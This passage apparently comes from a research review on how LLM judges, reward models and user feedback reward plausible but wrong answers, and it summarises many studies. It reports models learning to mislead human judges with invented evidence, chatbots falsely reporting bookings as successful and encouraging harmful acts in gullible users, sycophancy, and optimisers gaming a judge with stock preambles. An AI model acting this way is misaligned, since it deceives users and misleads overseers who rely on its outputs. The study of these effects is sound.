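An LLM judge often grades text from its own model, which can also create a kind of conflict of interest. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the models' names hidden. The researchers compared the rank each answer got from its own model with the average rank it got from the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, its quality can't explain a gap between them.

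All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5's gap of 0.97 was nearly the largest it could have been, because the other judges already ranked its answers about second.

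Revealing the names narrowed the average gap only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same questions, so the judges were probably responding to something in the text. Names can matter in other settings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's shifts the verdict. Length also mattered in the medical rankings, where an answer twice as long tended to place 1.31 positions higher, although longer answers may also have been more complete.

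The gap may have a cause other than favouritism. A model that rates a treatment best will recommend it when answering and approve of it when judging, and the other seven models could be wrong. A review by doctors might settle this, but it was still incomplete. Careless ranking could also explain the small gaps of the Qwen models, because it would pull weak answers up towards the middle of the list. It can't explain the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other judges already placed its answers near the middle.

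Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested language-model judges on requirements that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or code passes a test. When an answer failed a requirement, a judge could be over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if the answer was its own. The most extreme figure was for GPT-5, which was 20 times more likely to wrongly pass its own code than code from unrelated models. But GPT-5 was 97% accurate on that task, and when a judge makes few mistakes, a handful can produce a huge ratio. On the instruction-following test, only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically significant bias. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found the same tendency,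 to varying degrees, among models that judge image captions.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the earlier evidence for self-preference reflects confusion rather than favouritism. A model that answers a question wrongly is often a poor judge of that question too, and may pick its own wrong answer by guessing. The researchers repeated four earlier studies and added a control that replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers about 65% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time, so only the 23-point difference counts as self-preference. Across all the experiments, about 90% of the measured effect disappeared with this control.

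The remaining tenth was concentrated in certain models, and larger models tended to show more of it. The overall figure may understate the problem in current systems, because the judges in these repeated studies were mostly small or several generations old. Confusion also lowers accuracy, because a confused judge still approves wrong answers. But writers can exploit it less, since guesses don't consistently favour one kind of text.

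### When a bias becomes a harmful loop

A biased evaluator can mislead readers by what it selects, even if no author changes their work to suit it. Feedback can make the work itself less accurate only if authors can exploit the bias with less effort than it takes to improve the work.

Suppose an author has ten hours to revise and wants the highest score from an evaluator. Each hour of checking facts adds two points, and each hour of polishing the prose adds three, so the author will spend all ten hours on polish. If polish stops raising the score after two hours, because the text can't sound any more assured, the author will spend the other eight checking facts. The evaluator's preference for polish then takes only a fifth of the time away from checking.

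By this test, the penalty for hedging is among the most dangerous biases. A model can easily delete "I'm not entirely sure" even when it can't produce the right answer, and the deletion removes a warning that readers need. A preference for whichever answer comes first does little harm, because the writer doesn't control the order. Referees' disagreements are also hard to exploit, because an author can't learn to please a taste that changes with every referee. Mahoney's reviewers expected to agree about the methods at a level of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was 0.03.

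If self-preference added the same bonus to everything a judge's own model wrote, it would distort comparisons between models but wouldn't change the ranking of that model's own answers, so it would do no harm when the judge picks the best of them. The results with hidden names make it plausible that the judge instead gives higher scores to more familiar text. If so, training on those scores would push the model towards its most typical phrasing, whether or not the content was right. Pombal and colleagues warn of this feedback loop in systems that improve themselves, but their experiments measure only the bias.

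Two experiments measured how a bias affected answers, and both found modest effects. Fein and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, before and after removing the influence of length. The correction cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007, but the share of chosen answers that were correct rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The length bias was already weak in this setting, and it has less influence on a choice among finished answers than it would have in training.

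Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an LLM judge reward agreement. They then trained a small model for 1,000 steps using grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed those values. When the instructions emphasised them, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised this rate and sometimes lowered it.

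An LLM judge's comments can mislead a writer even when its verdict is right. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' reasons with those of human critics and found that 20 to 30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. Another language model made the comparison, so some of these critiques may have been sound but different from the human ones. In one example, a judge correctly chose between two answers about the French Revolution, but called both factually correct and praised the winner for its structure. A human critic had found historical errors in the losing answer. A writer who revised that answer to suit the judge would have reorganised it and kept the errors.

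## Training experiments: do models learn to convince instead of being right?

A model can win a biased evaluator's approval without being right, but training may or may not make it do so habitually. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the best-known early measurement of this in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. With more optimisation, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. Because the standard of quality was itself a reward model, the experiment showed that a model can exploit flaws in an imitation of an evaluator, but left open whether the same outputs would fool people.

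### Judges with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks with answer keys. In the reading task, the model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and a question, chose between two answers, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

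For the reading task, the researchers trained two models, each against a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, collected in an earlier experiment on debate, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how people check code. Their judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This rule matched the judges' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) nearly as well as the judges matched each other (0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

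Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers, and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. The freelancers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written each answer.

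| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved | Judges' verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The paper's abstract says approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the judges approved wrong answers about 60% more often in both cases. With the task-specific reward model, the judges were wrong more than half the time.

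Judges used the full three minutes on the reading task for both models and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds versus 540), so laziness doesn't explain the extra errors. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the setup, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

The judges' comments show that before RLHF, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics that one judge cited as a reason to agree. Programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written after RLHF passed all of the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, while the one written before RLHF passed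 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but usually failed the first test a judge tried.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had judges assess answers to a subset of the questions. The models gave more correct answers, and approval of wrong answers increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than RLHF itself, were the main reason errors became more convincing.

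### Whether the reading task gave models a fair chance

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR 2026) found serious problems in the original study's code for the reading task. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but never the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

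The model in training had little more information, because the code cut its input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of a typical story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86 to 88% lacked enough information to settle the question. They had become suspicious when their own reruns produced models that gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. When the input rarely contains the answer and the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training can teach a model little except how to argue. In terms of the covariance formula, such a reward can hardly favour correct answers.

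They then reran the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task in three ways:

| Setup | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| Original code | Reward rose and accuracy fell slightly |
| Full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and changed prompts | Reward rose and accuracy reached 72% |
| Shortened stories, with the newer model and changed prompts | Accuracy stayed close to chance, but did not fall as reward rose |

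The second result reverses the original finding. Accuracy in that run started at 49%, about chance, whereas the original study's model ended at about 50%. One of the changed prompts asked the model to reason before answering, which may have helped. But full stories clearly mattered a lot, because accuracy stayed near chance without them.

The third result is harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing story text, yet it did not return when they removed that text. The newer model or the changed prompts must therefore have prevented it, at least by their definition, but they did not test the two changes separately. They count a model as reward hacking only if its accuracy falls while its reward rises. This excludes a model that grows steadily more persuasive while its accuracy stays the same, which is what Wen and colleagues reported.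 Only human judges could have settled whether the model in the third run became more convincing, and the re-examination didn't include any.

The original team replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information. They argued that real raters can't check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the article imitates the supervision companies get. They also pointed out that they had never prompted or rewarded a model to deceive people, and that common training software shortens long inputs, which smaller companies may have to accept.

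This is a reasonable defence of a weak reward, but the experiment went further than that defence justifies. In three minutes, a person can read perhaps a fifth of a 5,000-token passage and search the rest for a quotation. The study's judges could do this, but the reward model couldn't. A rater's lack of time is also no reason to hide the story from the model writing the answer. A company with that problem would normally want to fix it. The paper described its pipeline as standard and did not mention either restriction.

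The human measurements still stand. Trained models made people approve more wrong answers, even though nobody had designed the rewards to encourage deception. But the reading task no longer supports the conclusion that ordinary RLHF does this when the model can find the right answer and the evaluator can check it. The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but most problems were intact and the reward depended on running the program. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that task without the limits, but they doubted that the limits explained most of the effect.

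### Paid raters and users

The re-examination distinguishes between paid raters and users. A paid rater usually judges answers to other people's prompts, and the model has no information about who that rater will be, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average. A user who clicks a thumbs-up has revealed their hopes, beliefs and weaknesses to the model during the conversation.

Suppose 98 users in 100 give a thumbs-up to sound advice and a thumbs-down to harmful encouragement, and the other two do the opposite. A thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1. A model that can't tell the users apart does best by giving everyone sound advice, for an average of 0.96. If it can tell them apart, it can average 1.00 by giving harmful encouragement to just those two. The gain is only 0.04, but the model loses no reward from the other 98, so the reward does nothing to discourage the harmful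 encouragement.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user feedback would teach a chatbot to manipulate or deceive users. They started with a safety-trained chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The conversations covered therapy-like talks, bookings, advice on risky actions, and political questions.

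Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking software failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. This resembles the repair agent that hides its error messages from an evaluator who sees only the log. In the therapy conversations, users wanted support for things like drug use or violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

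The researchers then made only a minority of the therapy users susceptible, describing them to the chatbot as gullible or overly dependent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. Differences in the users' descriptions other than the word "gullible" also produced this effect. In the 2% case, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because the tests contained few, if any, conversations of the kind that triggered the behaviour.

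Two attempts at prevention had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to stop the harmful therapy advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have been falsely reassured. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to discourage users from booking instead, which the filter was worse at catching.

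These results depend on how the researchers simulated users. They chose situations in which they expected harmful behaviour and wrote the instructions that made some users reward it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their setup for advice on risky actions is unrealistic, and the experiment can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. It does show that a small number of such users can be enough for a model to learn the behaviour, provided it can recognise them. The model learned this strategy without anyone demonstrating it, and larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

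Williams and colleagues cited the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, reasoning that if models can fool paid raters, fooling users should be easier. The re-examination weakens that evidence. Micah Carroll, who co-led the work on simulated users, also helped write the re-examination. He and the other critics still consider the danger from user feedback real, but they question how strongly the reading experiment supports the same concern about paid raters.

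A model may also tailor its answers to users without further training on their feedback. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before the question in tests of 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points.

### A bias that comes with better answers

The raters in these experiments made mistakes or had harmful preferences. But training can also strengthen a bias that raters don't share, if the bias tends to appear in answers they rightly prefer. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model to demonstrate this. When a prompt contained "can you", the model tended to give either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't.

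GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers paired each prompt's best answer with its worst and used the pairs for training. In 41% of the pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. Human raters produced a similar imbalance.

When two answers were otherwise similar, the evaluator, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" 76.9% of the time. A comparison records which answer won but not why, so the reward model learned to give higher scores for the word as well as for quality.

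Training on these comparisons raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%, both with the reward model and with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Best-of-16 raised the share from 20% to 60%. The answers also improved by GPT-4.1's standards, so its approval was at least partly deserved.

Best-of-N amplified stray mentions of AI, which do little harm, but it also amplified all nine other biases the researchers tested, including claims that one sex is superior, promotion of particular brands and a desire for self-preservation. If well-written answers contain more unsupported claims, the same process could reduce accuracy even though the raters always chose well.

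Separate experiments found that the bias grew because the biased answers were better. When the researchers made them only slightly better than the others, best-of-16 still raised the bias from 11% to 33%, but when the two kinds were about equally good, the bias didn't grow. Using reward models that had never seen the tainted comparisons didn't help, since they also favoured the better answers, which were more often biased. Several reward models designed to resist such problems either let the bias grow or improved the answers much less.

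Tampering does not require intent, only that the model's better responses also tend to be more biased. Hahm and colleagues created this link deliberately. They also trained two ordinary models against a reward model that had learned from the tainted comparisons, and the bias grew much less, from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. They leave open whether such strong links arise in normal training.

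### Sycophancy from neutral-looking preferences

A developer could have found the bias involving the word "AI" by searching the preferred answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where such a search would not work. The researchers studied OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research had proved the answer wrong.

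Before preference training, the model had gone through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learned to imitate example answers. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time at that stage and 32% of the time after DPO.

No evaluator judged the individual answers in nearly half of the preference pairs. Instead, the developers took one answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and labelled the large model's answer as better. This shortcut is sensible because the large model usually writes better answers, but the large model also backs down when challenged 22.5 times as often as the small one.

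Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts and answers were the same in both cases, so the labels caused the difference. But swapping the labels isn't a solution, because it also teaches the model to prefer a much weaker model's writing.

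The mathematics of DPO suggests how a behaviour can spread in this way. If one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels for an answer $y$ is

$$r(y)=\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the preferred and rejected models would write it. If a challenge makes the preferred model 22.5 times as likely to give way, then giving way has an implied reward of $\ln 22.5$, or about 3.1. The data need not contain a single such challenge, provided the student picks up the general difference between the two models from their other answers. The researchers tested this with 15 pairs of models, and the logarithm of the ratio between their rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

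An auditor would have found almost nothing to flag in the data. Only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model abandoning a correct answer. When only one answer in a pair endorsed the user's premise, that answer won 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false. The labels appeared to reward agreeing with users who were right and correcting users who were wrong.

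Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to raters who favour agreement over correction, an explanation that doesn't fit this case. Their formula for how training changes a behaviour could still hold, because it starts from the reward, whatever produced it. But a developer can't rule out a reward for sycophancy by checking that the labels don't favour it.

The researchers also filtered out as many as 60,000 pairs that a detection method had linked to sycophancy, but this didn't reduce it either. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs, less than a third of the full dataset, were enough to produce the full increase. Choosing answers from a varied pool of models was safer. The part of OLMo 3's data made this way produced less than half of the increase. Tülu 3's preference data came entirely from a varied pool, and its sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues substituted pairs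 from the large and small models, its sycophancy more than doubled.

Every question in their test began with a correct answer, so a model that had become more willing to reconsider could only do worse. The test therefore shows the harm in giving in to users, but not whether the same willingness might help when the user is right.

Other experiments have also passed traits to models through data that don't mention them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training on 25,000 preference pairs, selected from 740,000 to encourage sycophancy, increased sycophancy even though such pairs look unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an LLM judge passed a hidden preference to a student model through its scores alone. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model, so transfer through scores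 may matter mostly when judge and student are closely related.

### How much comes before preference training

If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, models would be much less sycophantic just before it than just after. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three models with public training records. The table gives their sycophancy rates after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training.

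| Measure of sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user in personal matters | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the rate in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the other five, it lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

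For OLMo 3, this seems hard to reconcile with a rise from 12% to 32%, but the tests differed. Blank and colleagues used short challenges and required a one-line answer, while Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals that ended with citations. A model that already gives way to the stronger pressure 60% of the time may still become much more likely to give way to a simple "Are you sure?" For Tülu 3, both teams found that preference training slightly reduced the tendency to abandon correct answers.

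The low average can therefore hide large effects that depend on the preference data and the kind of pressure a user applies. It is still evidence against blaming preference training for most sycophancy, at least in models of this size. The final stage of OLMo 3's training, which rewarded answers that a program could check, raised its agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points, more than preference training had, so rewarding checkable answers doesn't guarantee less sycophancy on questions without an answer key.

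Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for the source of the sycophancy, using a pattern in the models' internal activity that they had linked to it. In each model, the four datasets that activated the pattern most strongly came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. But within the preference data, preferred answers activated the pattern more than rejected ones in all three models, so the labels pushed towards sycophancy on average, even where measured sycophancy didn't increase.

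Supervised fine-tuning and preference training are also not fully separate, because larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Some of the sycophancy that the smaller models acquired before their own preference training may therefore have come from earlier evaluators' approval.

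## Revision loops between AI writers and AI judges

An evaluator's comments can also steer a model that receives no further training. Revision loops between two models are the closest AI counterpart to peer review. Researchers can keep every version and have people who took no part in the revision grade them all, a check that journals can rarely make.

### College essays

Pan and colleagues started their essay loop with 23 real application essays and used the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, as both author and judge. Neither role was told that the other was a language model. Each essay went through five rounds of revision in each of four settings, which differed in how much of the earlier exchange each role could see. This gave 92 trajectories per model, each consisting of an essay and its five revisions.

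They hired 23 annotators, all native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject, to grade the results. Three annotators graded each version using the judge's rubric, and nobody graded two versions from the same trajectory. A second copy of the judge, the *offline judge*, also graded each version without seeing the exchange that produced it.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge, which was the same model with the same rubric, remained close to the annotators. The gap must therefore come from the judge taking part in the exchange, not from an ordinary preference for its own model's writing.

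The four settings give a clue as to how:

| Earlier rounds the author saw | Earlier rounds the judge saw | Gap between the judge and the annotators (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |

The gap appeared only when the author and the judge had the same amount of history. The judge had one earlier round in both the first and third settings, but the gap was clear in only one of them. This is evidence against the explanation that the judge simply rewarded the author for taking its advice, as *eLife*'s reviewers may have done when they rated revisions they had asked for. Pan and colleagues suggest that a growing shared history weakens the effect of the instructions that keep the two roles apart, so the author and judge come to misread the rubric in the same way.

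This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. With only 23 essays in each setting, a moderate gap could easily miss statistical significance. Finding a significant gap in one setting but not in another also doesn't show that the two gaps differ. If the pattern held up, giving the two roles different histories would be an easy remedy.

The problem was smaller with GPT-4. Its judge also scored the middle versions higher than the annotators did, but their scores were rising by the end. Stronger models may be less prone to this kind of reward hacking, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

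### Why grammar improved but depth did not

With GPT-3.5, the judge's and the annotators' scores both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The annotators' scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few.

One of the published GPT-3.5 trajectories shows how the judge's scores could rise without much improvement. The student had written about leading a choral speaking team whose members skipped practice. The judge gave the essay 5 out of 10 for details and criticized its lack of vivid sensory description. The AI author changed "My head started to ache" to "A throbbing headache began to form", made similar substitutions elsewhere, and got an 8. The judge then asked how the experience had shaped the student's leadership style. The AI author added two sentences stating that it had shaped the student's understanding of leadership and influenced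 their style. The mark for depth rose from 7 to 9, and the judge praised the essay for showing this influence.

In the next round, the author returned the essay unchanged. The judge marked it one point lower for depth and two points lower for details, so its scores were noisy as well as generous.

An author model can correct a comma using only the text it is given, and the judge and the annotators will mostly agree with the correction. Adding depth takes a memory or an insight that the student never supplied. The model can't interview the student, so it writes sentences that only sound deep. Pan and colleagues propose that the judge accepts such sentences because it is the same model as the author and relies on the same shortcuts. They didn't test this by pairing an author with a judge from a different model. Shared shortcuts also can't be the full explanation, because the offline judge had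 them too and its scores stayed close to the human ones.

The rubric also doesn't cover whether the added sentences are accurate. According to one, the student went on to foster "an environment of motivation and collaboration", which the original essay never mentioned. Neither the judge nor the annotators could check whether this was true.

### Harmful side effects and inflated scores

In one of two other 2024 studies that found related problems, Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt had a model repeatedly revise tweets to attract more engagement, as judged by simulated people. They report that the tweets became more toxic as the model optimised them. This differs from what happened to the essays, because the engagement scores could have been correct. The harm was in the tweets' toxicity, which nobody had asked the evaluator to measure.

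In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied models that judged and revised their own work for up to ten rounds. They tested six models on translating languages such as Yoruba and Igbo into English. They also tested some of the models on mathematics problems and on writing a text that had to include about 30 given words. A model kept a revision only if it scored the new version higher than the old one.

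In translation, the models' scores for their own work rose while its measured quality stayed flat. The researchers mostly measured quality with software that compares a translation to a correct one, but a graduate student also graded 50 translations from before and after refinement for each of three models. The student found no measurable improvement in any of the three. On a 25-point scale, GPT-4 initially scored its translations 8.1 points higher than the student did, and 14.6 points higher after ten rounds. The gap grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5.

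In one example, the correct translation says that some four-month-old mice used to have diabetes and no longer do. A score of 0 means a perfect translation.

| GPT-4's translation | GPT-4's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| "At this point, we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| "Currently, we have four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −10 | −12 |
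| "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | 0 | −11 |

The final version has the wrong animal, the wrong number and the wrong medical history, and GPT-4 found no fault in it. When an outside program with access to the correct translation marked the location and severity of each error, without correcting any, GPT-4 produced a nearly perfect version in two revisions. It had been able to write a better translation, but its own feedback had not identified the errors.

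Some of the inflation would occur even with an unbiased judge, because keeping only higher-scoring versions also selects for scores that are high by chance. Suppose all eleven versions of a translation are equally good and the judge's scores vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the eleven scores would be about 1.6 standard deviations, or 4.8 points, above the average, which is most of the 6.5-point increase in GPT-4's overrating.

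In another experiment by Xu and colleagues, each model paraphrased a different system's translations in its own style. The paraphrases were worse than the originals, but the models rated them as improvements, which luck can't explain. The models seem to have favored their own phrasing, and repeated revision gives a model more chances to introduce it. Another program's ratings of fluency and clarity did rise during refinement, so the improvement was in how the translations read.

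The word-inclusion task went better. GPT-3.5 included every required word in about 2% of its first attempts and in about 20% by the fifth round. It overestimated this improvement, which probably occurred because a missing word is easy to find and add.

### Tests with newer models

No one seems to have repeated the essay experiment with current models and human graders, so it is unknown whether the same gap would appear today. More recent experiments test parts of the question.

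Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine learning papers ten times each. They told it to improve the writing and preserve every claim and number, and gave it no feedback from a judge between rounds. The revisions soon shrank to almost nothing. At the lowest randomness setting, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the last about 0.03%. After an average of 2.6 rounds, the model reached a version it did not change further.

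These abstracts did not keep changing, so repeated rewriting alone was not enough to drive them ever further from the original. In the essay loops, the judge asked for more detail even after seeing an unchanged essay. The judge's demands may therefore sustain the pressure to revise, although the two experiments also used different models, texts and instructions.

A Gemini model compared versions of ten of the abstracts and chose the last version every time. It also gave every version a perfect score for technical fidelity, but no person checked those scores. Brierley and colleagues found that changing a few words can alter an abstract's conclusion, and a judge reading for style could miss such a change.

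*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) provides direct evidence that judges still approve wrong answers because they are plausible. One judge, which saw a model's answer but had no correct answer to compare it with, had a false-positive rate of 72%. The rate fell to about 1% when the judge had to commit to its own answer first. The judge could evidently have caught most of these errors, but seeing a plausible answer kept it from doing so.

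*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a production system that identified defects and explained them. An LLM judge scored the explanations, and an optimising program rewrote the system's instructions to raise the score. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so the optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a stock preamble full of them. Wahi (2026) reports in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

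This is a single case without a control group, but it shows reward hacking that outlasts a revision loop within one document. The model's parameters stayed the same, but the preamble was now part of its standing instructions and would have appeared in every later explanation. At least people can read such instructions easily, unlike parameters. The judge was also less reliable than it looked, agreeing with human labels on 80% of the 15 examples used to tune it but only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

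### AI-written papers and AI reviewers

In automated research, *CycleResearcher* (2024) paired a model that writes research papers with CycleReviewer, a reward model that simulates peer review. The reviewer scored the writer's papers, the developers trained the writer to favour higher-scoring kinds of paper, and the cycle repeated. Unlike the essay loops, this one changed the writer's parameters. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *AppliedScientist* that the system ran no new experiments as it refined its papers, so it could improve its account of the research but not the evidence.

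The developers concluded that the papers approached the quality of human preprints "in simulated reviews". Those reviews came from the same kind of evaluator that trained the writer, so they are a poor guide to what human readers would think. CycleReviewer may also have been a poor reviewer. When Vats and colleagues had a language model compare its reports with those of their own AI reviewer, the model rated their reviewer's reports more technically accurate at least 99% of the time. They were testing their own product, but the margin is very large.

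In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked both people and AI reviewers to judge AI-written papers. They took 100 human-written submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and had an AI system write a paper on the same topic as each. Because running the experiments would have cost too much, the system predicted its results, with a limit on how impressive they could be. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored the AI-written papers higher on average than the human-written ones, by 0.14 to 0.33 points on a ten-point scale, and the AI-written papers' share of acceptances was 9 to 24 percentage points higher.

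People didn't share this preference. The researchers showed annotators with graduate-level training in computer science the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most favoured the AI-written paper, without saying who had written which. The annotators preferred the human-written paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the AI-written one in 10. These were the AI reviewers' most extreme verdicts, so the disagreement over all 100 pairs was probably smaller. Still, the results in the AI-written papers were guesses, and three AI reviewers from different companies preferred them to papers that reported real experiments. *BadScientist* also reports that fabricated papers have received good scores from LLM reviewers.

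Li and colleagues then had an AI system revise low-scoring papers in response to the AI reviews. The average scores rose with every reviewer:

| AI reviewer | Human-written papers | AI-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.99 → 5.29 | 5.37 → 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.21 → 5.47 | 5.73 → 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.77 → 6.04 | 5.65 → 5.92 |

As with *eLife*'s ratings, some of this increase would have happened without any revision, because an unusually harsh first review tends to be followed by a milder one.

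Li and colleagues examined 22 of the revised papers and listed 230 complaints that appeared in reviews of the originals but not in reviews of the revisions. Rewriting could not have resolved 56 of these, such as requests for new baselines. Annotators found that the revisions had addressed 81 of the other 174, so about two-thirds of the 230 complaints disappeared without being fixed. Li and colleagues regard the 81 as consistent with the higher scores, which is fair, but counting every missing complaint as solved would nearly triple the true number.

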